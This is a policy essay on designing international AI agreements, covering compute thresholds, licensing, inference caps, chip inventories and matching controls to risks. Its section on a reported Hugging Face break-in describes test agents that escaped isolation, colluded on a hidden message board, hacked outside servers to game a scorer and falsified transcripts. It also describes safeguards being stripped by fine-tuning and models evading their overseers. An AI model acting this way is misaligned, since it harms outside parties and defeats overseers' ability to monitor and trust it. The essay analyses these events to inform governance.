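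DeepSeek was a new company when it trained DeepSeek-V3 with far less computation than the thresholds in the American laws and bills. The two data centers built by its parent, High-Flyer, also cost far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies would miss dangerous systems if the ability to build them spread widely. If only a few smaller firms could build such systems, a second set of rules might cover them. Otherwise, governments might have to restrict who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, but recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

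A treaty meant to stop dangerous training cannot exempt small new companies, because a rival could put its best researchers in one. Its limits on training runs would need to apply regardless of who owned the chips. Licensing could then add duties for the largest developers.

A company that is denied a license in the United States might train its model through a subsidiary in a country with weaker rules. The July text of the FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' money together, but it defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition leaves out a subsidiary that the company owns directly. Lawmakers could easily correct the wording, but they would also have to decide whether a parent counts as a frontier developer if its subsidiary does all the training.

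A developer refused permission in one country might go ahead in another, as a satellite company once did. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused to authorize four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian startup, because they might be too small to track. Swarm launched them from India the next month. It later paid a $900,000 penalty, but the satellites were already in orbit. An AI treaty could make both the developer's home state and the state hosting its computers responsible, so that the developer would need permission from each. A ban on selling chips to states without certification would also make such a move harder.

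### Who benefits from licensing

Critics of licensing argue that it protects established companies. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, audits and reports over a much bigger budget. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 2 percent of a $1 billion research budget but 40 percent of a $50 million one. Established companies also have more money for lobbying, and a government that can refuse approval could favor its friends.

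A high threshold addresses part of this objection. Representative Scott Franklin defended the July bill as covering only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A startup with a $50 million budget would have few duties or none, and by the time it spent $1 billion it could afford to comply. A high threshold does not address favoritism. Published criteria and a right of appeal would be better remedies for that.

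The objection becomes stronger if a treaty also limits total computing capacity. A newcomer could then grow only if an existing company gave up capacity, and the government would have to decide which one. Countries without leading developers might see the agreement as a cartel, much as India objected that the NPT divided the world into permitted and forbidden nuclear powers. Certification open to any state that met the standards would help, but it would not give those states more chips. But fewer developers are easier to inspect, so the agreement's verifiers may prefer a concentrated industry.

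A more serious problem is that governments may not enforce the rules against projects they want to succeed. Aviation audits work largely because every government wants its airliners to land safely. A government that believes it is in a race for superintelligence may want its leading company to break the limits, and can still show foreign auditors good laws, well-trained inspectors and tidy license files. The Soviet Union, for example, was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention while it ran a secret biological weapons program through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency.

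Supporters of licensing can answer that it still deals with the more ordinary danger of a company acting against its government's wishes. It would also leave records and create a staff of inspectors, any of whom might report a violation. Foreign auditors could choose some companies at random and accompany the national inspectors. These measures would make it riskier for a government to run a secret program through a licensed company, but the government could use an unlicensed laboratory instead. Other states would have to look for that laboratory's chips to find it.

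## Deployment, fine-tuning and inference

Most of the draft agreements put their strictest limits on the work done before a model is finished, although a license can bind a company for as long as it operates. Once the model is finished, the company uses it internally, often well before anyone outside sees it, and may then release it to the public. People who obtain the weights can modify them. Each use of the model also takes computation, and a company can increase that amount without training anything.

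The MIRI draft leaves much of what happens after training unregulated. Article I forbids states to deploy superintelligence, but once an approved training run has ended, Article IV does not restrict who may use the model or how many copies they run. The draft's research restrictions also do not cover methods that keep a model's parameters fixed, such as writing better prompts.

### How more inference improves a finished model

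The simplest way to get better answers from a finished model is to ask it the same question many times. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model solved 71.0 percent of the problems from an American mathematics competition with one attempt at each, and 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers. The weights were the same, but each problem took 64 times as much computation.

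Repetition helps most when someone can check each attempt, as in hacking, where the attacker can often see whether an attack got in. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98^100) of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Repetition doesn't help if the model can't do the task at all.

A model can also work on one task for longer. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The MIRI draft starts to monitor training runs at about 500 times that amount, and it doesn't count the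 compute used to run a model this way.

A limit on training therefore affects how much computation each result takes more than it limits what a model can do. The amount of computation still matters. In the institute's tests, each tenfold increase brought a roughly similar gain, so two more gains of that size would take 100 times as much computation. A company would soon run out of chips unless it could keep buying more.

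In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws triggered by the scale of training would become less effective if companies turned to inference for their gains. Caputo thought pretraining might be reaching its limits, but OpenAI's rapid fall in pretraining loss in 2026 makes that less likely. The warning still applies if pretraining keeps improving, since companies can improve inference at the same time. Scher and colleagues mention OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that progress may come to rely less on large training runs. They see a major risk to their agreement in a breakthrough that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, partly because it might come with little warning.

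### What a little fine-tuning can do

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) briefly fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba on worked solutions to hard problems. Its score on the mathematics competition that DeepSeek used rose from 27 to 50 percent. Making the model reason for longer added another 7 points, although on a test of 30 problems that is only two more correct answers. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Assuming the chips ran at their full rated speed, it used at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or a four-hundredth of the amount that requires approval.

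The result depended on earlier, much larger training runs. Alibaba had already trained the open model, and a stronger model from Google had written the solutions. Fine-tuning seems better at bringing out abilities that a model nearly has than at creating new ones. In August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a closed model it had released that April.

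Safeguards are much easier to remove. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers reported that very little further training could strip them from a range of open models. In one test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b complied with 13 percent of harmful requests before this training and 93 percent after it.

Developers can make a model harder to fine-tune for dangerous uses by keeping dangerous material out of its original training data. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters without texts on dangerous biology, and these models resisted up to 300 million tokens of later training on the subject. That much training takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the usual formula, which is far below any threshold in the drafts. The models could also use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

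A FLOP limit low enough to prevent changes this small would also restrict ordinary users, and the MIRI draft's limit on post-training targets only large changes. To keep safeguards in place, a treaty would have to apply before a model is published, or during pre-training if the safeguard is filtered data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026). It used ExploitGym, a benchmark on which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that protect its public service to measure the models' full ability.

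OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work on a task on their own with software tools. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

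Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make, so the attack did not raise their scores.

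Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They then broke further into OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI investigated only after an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. Axios adds that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

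The attack relied heavily on inference. The agents that drove it used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and by pooling their findings they reached results that Wijk and colleagues think even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. Some agents sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the others.

But the behavior had begun during training, in May and June. While OpenAI was using reinforcement learning on new research models, agents that were supposed to be isolated left messages for one another and reached the internet. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the prototype. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at the company and did not examine this earlier period, so this account relies on OpenAI's own review.

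### Which object would have covered it

The five candidates would have applied to different parts of the incident:

| Regulated object | What a rule could have covered |
|---|---|
| Chips | Who owned them and where they were |
| Data centers | What the agents were doing, if inspectors monitored inference as well as training |
| Training runs | The runs in May and June, and whether the model could exist at all |
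| Weights | How OpenAI stored the prototype, and any transfer or publication of it |
| Developers | Safeguards during tests, monitoring and the response to early signs |

A strict limit on training would have prevented the incident most completely. OpenAI has not published how much computation the prototype took, but it was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Leading models had passed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP years earlier. A higher threshold might not have covered the prototype. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP had left the incident outside regulation.

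The MIRI draft also lets its technical body pause a run if the model behaves worryingly, and in this case the model did. Inspectors might not have recognized the behavior, however, since OpenAI measured how it had spread only after using hindsight to improve its monitoring tools.

Among rules that would have let OpenAI build the model, duties on the developer fit this case best, because they could have required staff to relay a warning, which a rule about chips or weights would not have done. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI's security staff cleared the board as a side effect of repairs, and the evaluations resumed.

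A law that applied only on release would not have covered the prototype. The European Union's AI Act has a version of this problem, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exclusion covers OpenAI's testing. Their argument is supported by the fact that OpenAI had not released the prototype. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were acting on real servers, although OpenAI had intended a closed test. The argument is also harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not an internal prototype. In early December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

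### A cap on inference

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes limits on both training and inference in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No one could train a system with more than 10^27 FLOP or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP per second, the rated speed of about 100,000 H100 chips. A 2023 American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting of computing clusters with that much capacity but did not limit their use.

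A cap on capacity is fairly easy to verify at a declared site. Inspectors multiply the number of chips by their speed and don't need to tell training from inference. The MIRI draft could have a similar effect indirectly, since its Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

But Aguirre's cap is far too high to have affected the break-in. Suppose all 1,200 agents had run at once, each producing 50 tokens a second with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token:

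1,200 × 50 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second

This equals about 12 H100s running at their rated speed. Chips usually run well below that speed when they generate text, so the attack might have needed 100 or more, which would still fit in a shipping container. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, and the estimate leaves out the computation the agents spent on reading. Even if the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the attack would have used about 1.2 percent of what Aguirre's cap allows.

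On the same assumptions, 10^20 FLOP per second would run about 10 million agents. The cap would therefore restrict a vast automated workforce but still allow a great deal of automated AI research. A treaty would also have to specify whether agents that cooperate count as one system. Otherwise, a company could split them into groups that each stay below the limit.

### Monitoring use, release and internal work

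Inspectors at a declared site could check what the models are doing as well as how fast they run. Article VII of the MIRI draft already requires continuous monitoring of chip use and lets the technical body limit the chips' speed, but mainly to prevent training. Checking for harmful inference is more intrusive because the evidence is in the prompts and answers, which include customers' private conversations and companies' secrets.

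A narrower duty would require companies to run automatic monitors on all their agents, including those in tests, and let inspectors confirm that the monitors were on. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public service would have flagged the incident as unsafe. A company can let a model attempt an attack inside a test and still watch for attempts to leave the test. But the records would need protection from the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

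A treaty could also require tests or permission before a company releases a model or uses it internally. Release is easy to observe, but it is not obvious when internal use begins. For example, OpenAI might reasonably have called its July work an evaluation rather than a deployment. A rule would work better if it applied as soon as a model could run code on a machine with any route to the internet, whatever the company called the activity.

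Because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, Scher and colleagues would regulate training first, which lets people keep using existing models. This order works only while finished models are fairly safe. They warn that governments would have to control inference too if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate enough AI research to find algorithms that made up for hardware limits. They would already consider cutting off remote access to AI models for countries outside the agreement.

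The break-in showed that running a model in a test can harm outsiders, though it was not a catastrophe. By late 2026, AI systems were also doing more AI research than when Scher and colleagues published their draft. An agreement negotiated now would probably need at least some controls on inference from the start.

### A treaty on the whole life cycle

The Framework Convention on AI, a treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in September 2024, covers the use of AI as well as its development. The Council is a human-rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The convention applies to "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it has no compute threshold.

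States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a state can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". States must ensure that risks are assessed repeatedly over a system's life and, where appropriate, require tests before its first use and after any significant modification. The testing requirement could cover a fine-tuned model even if the fine-tuning used little computation. States must also consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium.

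The convention exempts much of what an agreement between rival powers would need to cover. It does not cover national defense, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply to a test whose agents break into another company and take private data, but a company that expected its test to stay contained could argue that the convention did not apply before the test.

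Enforcement relies on national oversight bodies and reports to a conference of the parties. The convention does not provide for international inspectors, so it would give the United States or China little assurance about the other's laboratories.

The convention is also not yet in force. Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union has ratified it, on May 15, 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the European Union is not a member state. Even if four more signatories ratified it in December 2026, it would take effect on April 1, 2027 at the earliest.

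The European Union has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The dispute over the Act's research exclusion will therefore affect how much the convention covers in practice for those companies.

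## Chips and models that exist before the agreement

When an AI agreement enters into force, the world will already have more than 20 million AI chips and probably more than a hundred models that exceed the MIRI draft's training limit. The first inventory of these chips and models matters more than any later one, because inspectors check every later count against it. If a government leaves 10,000 chips out of its first register, its declared chips will still match the register at every visit, and inspectors will find no discrepancy.

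Drafters can treat the existing stock in several ways, and can treat chips differently from models:

| Treatment | Chips | Models | Treaty that did something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Track only new chips | Leave existing models alone | NPT, for five nuclear powers |
| Freeze | Allow no increase in the total | Allow no further training | SALT I, for missile launchers |
| Declare | Register every cluster | Register every model | NPT safeguards, for nuclear material |
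| Limit modification | Forbid upgrades without approval | Cap further training | Washington Naval Treaty, for the battleships that states kept |
| Destroy | Dismantle the chips | Delete the weights | Chemical Weapons Convention |

The MIRI draft requires states to declare existing chips and limits further training of existing models.

### The first 120 days

Article V gives states 120 days to find every covered cluster, move it into a declared facility and submit the first register. The register must include broken chips, but the draft does not specify how owners should account for chips they scrapped before the agreement began, so some registers will list fewer chips than the sales records even when states report honestly.

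In an appendix on locating hardware, Scher and colleagues set out a slower schedule, starting with the largest clusters:

| Date | Clusters that authorities should have found | Time the smallest of these would need for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

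The last row conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days for every cluster above sixteen. A state that followed the appendix would miss the treaty's deadline by more than a year. Negotiators would have to extend the deadline for small clusters or accept some late declarations.

Under the schedule, a cluster at the bottom of each size range has about enough time to finish one forbidden run before authorities find it. Larger clusters in the same range would finish sooner. One with 9,000 H100-equivalents needs about 31 hours for a run of 10^24 FLOP, so it could finish seven before day 10.

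On the first day of the agreement, officials and foreign inspectors would go to the largest sites to stop anyone from removing chips. They would then go through the sales records of chipmakers and server companies, and interview the technicians who build and maintain data centers. Governments could buy the chips in small clusters, or offer owners cheap electricity to run them in a monitored building. Police could also pose as buyers on the black market. A firmware update could make chips report their location, but owners hiding chips could decline to install it.

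Scher and colleagues assume that a few very large clusters hold most of the world's computing capacity, so they expect authorities to register most of the chips quickly, even though registering most of the clusters would take much longer. They also want governments to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect.

Chips that nobody has switched on yet are harder to find because they use no power and give off no heat. Inspectors would have to find them through shipping records. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 but that only 16 million were operating, assuming that installation takes about three months. The other four million would have been in crates or unfinished buildings.

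### What the missing 1.5 percent could do

Plan A estimates that a joint search could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

The size of the remainder depends on the world's total stock. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's finding that just over 60 very large sites accounted for about 12 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed capacity. That implies a total of about 44 million:

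12 million ÷ 0.27 ≈ 44 million

44 million × 0.015 = 660,000

The total is about twice the stock at the end of 2025. This fits the growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 that Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The missing 660,000 would be slightly more than the capacity of SpaceXAI, one of the leading American developers, which Epoch AI put at 615,000 in December 2025.

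With 8-bit numbers and half the rated speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, each H100-equivalent performs about 10^15 operations per second. The hidden chips would then need the following times:

| Hidden chips working together | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 660,000 | 26 minutes | 1.8 days |
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |

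Using 16-bit numbers would double all these times. The top row is unrealistic because a site with 660,000 chips would draw roughly 660 megawatts, and satellites would detect it. A government would more plausibly spread the chips over dozens of sites of about 10,000 each. A single site of that size could perform 10^26 FLOP in four months, although a secret project would also need computation for experiments.

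The estimate is ambiguous about whose chips are missing, because Astral Codex Ten applies the 98.5 percent first to all existing chips and then to each country's own chips. If each country hid 1.5 percent of its own stock, the United States would have about 475,000 hidden H100-equivalents and China 66,000, assuming their stocks match their shares of past sales (72 and 10 percent). China would then need 18 days to perform 10^26 FLOP, even with all its hidden chips working together.

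Finding 98.5 percent may be too optimistic. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips in China alone came to about twice the remaining 1.5 percent at the end of 2025. Chinese police could probably find many of them, but only if the Chinese government wanted them to. Independent researchers are getting better at locating large sites. Epoch AI's public map covered about 15 percent of the chips delivered by November 2025, according to 404 Media, and 27 percent of deployed capacity in July 2026. Most of the world's chips would still have to be traced through company records.

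Outsiders also don't know the total accurately enough to tell whether 1.5 percent is missing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that the true figure for a given chip could easily be 1.5 times higher or lower than its estimate. The estimates also leave out smaller manufacturers. Nvidia, TSMC and Huawei know their own output much more precisely, so inspectors would need access to these companies' production records, including those from before the agreement.

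### Whether new chips make the old ones unimportant

One objection to searching for existing chips is that new ones will soon outnumber them. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If growth continued at that rate for three years, the 44 million H100-equivalents of July 2026 would make up less than 6 percent of the total, and the missing 660,000 less than 0.1 percent. Governments could then skip a difficult search and monitor only new production.

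Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The hidden 660,000 chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 26 minutes, however many chips everyone else had. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same chips could do the equivalent of 27 times as much training after three years.

The objection carries more weight under Plan A, where a secret project would have to catch up with lawful developers who keep adding chips.

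Old chips eventually wear out. If a tenth of the hidden chips failed each year, about 59 percent would still work after five years. A government that could not secretly replace them would gradually lose its hidden stock, so tracking new chips slowly corrects mistakes in the first inventory. Delaying the search makes those mistakes larger. After another year of 2.6-fold growth, the same 1.5 percent would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

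### How inspectors checked South Africa and North Korea

Nuclear inspectors have several times had to judge whether a state with a once-secret nuclear program had declared all its nuclear material. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its first inventory that October. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty. Inspectors used old operating records from South Africa's enrichment plant to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. They concluded that the result was consistent with the declared amount.

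North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. But samples taken by IAEA inspectors showed that it had separated plutonium several times. When the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The agency could show that the first inventory was wrong, but it could not determine how much plutonium was missing.

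For chips, inspectors could copy the South African method by multiplying the number of silicon wafers a factory had processed by the number of working chips per wafer, then comparing the result with sales records and registers. They could not use chemical analysis as they did in North Korea, because a missing chip leaves no chemical trace. South Africa also wanted the agency to believe it and opened sites it had no duty to show, whereas a government planning to cheat would have good reason to hide or destroy its old records.

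### Why a freeze favors whoever has more

Governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons since the 1990s. In 1995 Gerald Shannon, a Canadian diplomat, found a compromise for the talks that called for a ban on production but let countries raise the issue of existing stocks. Pakistan wants the treaty to cover those stocks, because a ban on new production alone would preserve India's advantage. India and the main nuclear powers want it to cover only future production. Pakistan has blocked the start of formal negotiations for most of the time since 2009.

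A freeze on AI chips could cause the same dispute, with China in Pakistan's position. The United States has received about seven times as much computing capacity as China since 2022, and a freeze would preserve that lead. China could reasonably demand that the United States give up some of its chips first.

The American lead in chips would not last as long as a lead in plutonium, which stays usable for decades. Most of today's chips will need replacing within several years, so the two governments would also have to agree on who could buy the replacements. The MIRI draft lets its Executive Council cap the world's yearly chip production but includes no formula for dividing the chips.

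### Scrapping by name

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 directly reduced existing fleets. Its tables named the battleships and battlecruisers that the United States, Britain and Japan could keep and those they had to scrap. They had six months after the treaty took effect to make a ship useless for war, and eighteen months to finish scrapping it. Cheating was difficult because battleships are enormous and every navy knew its rivals' ships.

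The negotiators still disagreed about what already existed. The Americans wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, which they considered unfinished, but Japan insisted the ship was complete. In return for letting Japan keep it, the United States finished two battleships it had planned to scrap and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. Data centers under construction could cause similar arguments, especially if the building is ready but the chips have not arrived.

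An AI agreement could also list the largest data centers by name. The roughly 60 sites that Liang describes hold about a quarter of the world's capacity. But only three of the top 60 are in China, so requiring the largest sites to be scrapped would mainly affect the United States.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required states to declare their chemical weapons within 30 days of joining and to destroy them. The parties declared about 72,000 tonnes. The original deadline for destruction was 2007, but the United States did not finish until July 2023. Syria, which joined in 2013, amended its declaration many times after inspectors found gaps.

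The convention also doesn't require a state to declare weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 and left there, or dumped at sea before 1985. A state that abandoned weapons in another country must pay for their destruction, so Japan has spent decades digging up shells that its army left in China during the Second World War. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the state where chips are located must declare them, even if a foreign company owns them.

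Chips are much easier to destroy safely than nerve gas, but the loss would be expensive. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a stock of 44 million would be worth nearly $1.4 trillion. The real figure is probably lower, because newer chips cost less for the same speed.

### Models already above the limit

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. No exact current count exists because companies rarely publish how much computation they use. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) urges them to do so. If developers added models only at their average pace from 2023 to mid-2025, the total would have reached about 80 to 160 by December 2026. If the number doubled every year, roughly the rate Epoch AI projected for models above 10^26 FLOP, it would be about 130 to 270.

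The MIRI draft lets people keep and use models from before the agreement but counts any further training of them as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP per run. Otherwise a company could call the further training "pre-training" and use up to 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors don't need to know how much computation went into the original model, because the same limit applies to all of these models.

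Under a similar rule in the Washington treaty, states could rebuild the battleships they kept only to improve their defenses against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons, about a tenth of a typical battleship's weight. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the draft's limit is only one three-thousandth of the original computation. But while a few thousand tons of armor could not make an old battleship equal to a new one, a small amount of training can improve a model greatly.

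The draft does not define when a model starts to exist. Suppose a company is two months into a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP when the agreement takes effect. It would have to stop the run, but it already has a saved copy of the model that has had two-thirds of the planned training. If that copy counts as an existing model, the company can keep it, use it and train it a little more.

This gives developers a reason to train the largest models they can while governments are still negotiating. The NPT avoided this problem by setting its cut-off date in the past, so a country could not qualify as a nuclear power by hurrying to test a bomb. It recognized only states that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature.

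An AI agreement could likewise exempt only models that developers finished before the negotiations were announced. Companies would have to shut down any later model above the limit, so they would gain little by rushing. This would work for models that companies keep on their own servers, but a developer could defeat the rule by publishing a new model's weights before the agreement took effect, since nobody could recall the copies.

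## Matching the regulated object to the risk

Whether an object is suitable to regulate can depend on the risk. Published models that nobody can withdraw would badly weaken an agreement to prevent hacking, but they would do much less damage to an agreement to prevent superintelligence, as long as none of them came close to that level.

### The matching principle

An object suits a risk if controlling it interrupts the path to harm early enough, and if others can check that the control is working. A control comes early enough if:

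time to detect a violation + time to respond < time left before the harm

If inspectors noticed a forbidden training run within a month and governments needed two more months to agree on a response, governments could still stop a run that takes eight months. But if a thief copies a finished model, the owner may not notice for weeks, and the thief can use the model the same day.

The best object to regulate is usually the latest step in AI development that still leaves time to act, because controlling it disturbs fewer lawful users. Chips are therefore not always the best choice. Every other step depends on them, but so do hospitals, banks and ordinary users.

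How much checking a rule needs depends on who might cause the harm. If a rival government might cause it, foreign inspectors have to be able to check that government's compliance. If criminals might cause it, both governments usually want to stop them, so each can rely more on the other's police.

Applied to five risks, the principle gives these results:

| Risk | What interrupts the path | What comes too late | What has little effect |
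|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Limits on training runs and research, checked through chips and data centers | Rules on release | Checks on customers |
| Biological or cyber attack | Control of weights and access by the developer | Recalling published weights | Limits on large chip clusters |
| Military use | Rules on how armed forces make decisions | Investigation after a strike | Rules on publishing weights |
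| Concentration of power | Duties on developers, limits on one owner's share of chips | Rules on release | Location checks on chips |
| Economic disruption | National policy on jobs and taxes, perhaps limits on inference | Training limits, for models already in use | Security of weights |

### Loss of control

People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The drafters worry most about a scenario in which researchers at an AI company find better methods, train a more capable model and use it internally to build its successor. In that scenario, a model eventually evades its overseers and gathers enough resources that nobody can stop it.

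Limits on research and training runs apply before a dangerous model exists, and other states can check them through chips and data centers. Duties on the developer, such as monitoring its AI agents, apply later and work only if someone knows how to keep the model under control. In a letter of November 29, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026) warned the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

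The next day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. He named AI systems that build themselves as the danger. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

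The first three guardrails mainly concern developers, and the fourth concerns access and use. None of them limits chips, training runs or the speed of research. Governments could learn from disclosure and independent checks that a company was losing control of its models, but someone would also need the authority to make the company stop. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, which could fill the gap. Britain plans to seek international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so there would be no British law on which to base the compact.

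### Cyber and biological attacks

A cyberattack with AI requires a capable model, an attacker who can use it and a victim with unpatched software. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to prevent such attacks by controlling access to a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

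Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

A ban on the training run would have prevented both the attacks and the repairs that used Mythos Preview. Restricting access to the model allowed the repairs. Access could be restricted because the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled.

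Sources disagree about how much danger the restriction averted. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model had improved significantly at simulated multi-step attacks. But a month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) described a more measured reaction among security specialists. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. It also noted the skeptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of tests.

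Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so the restriction was a way to gain time. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, a competitor with a quarter of a leading model's ability would reach that model's current level in a little over nine months. A treaty could make the delay more useful by requiring every leading developer to give defenders early access.

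Open-weight models shorten the delay. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Moonshot says it removed hacking data before it published the weights of the next version (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). A treaty could require such filtering before publication without limiting how much computation a company uses.

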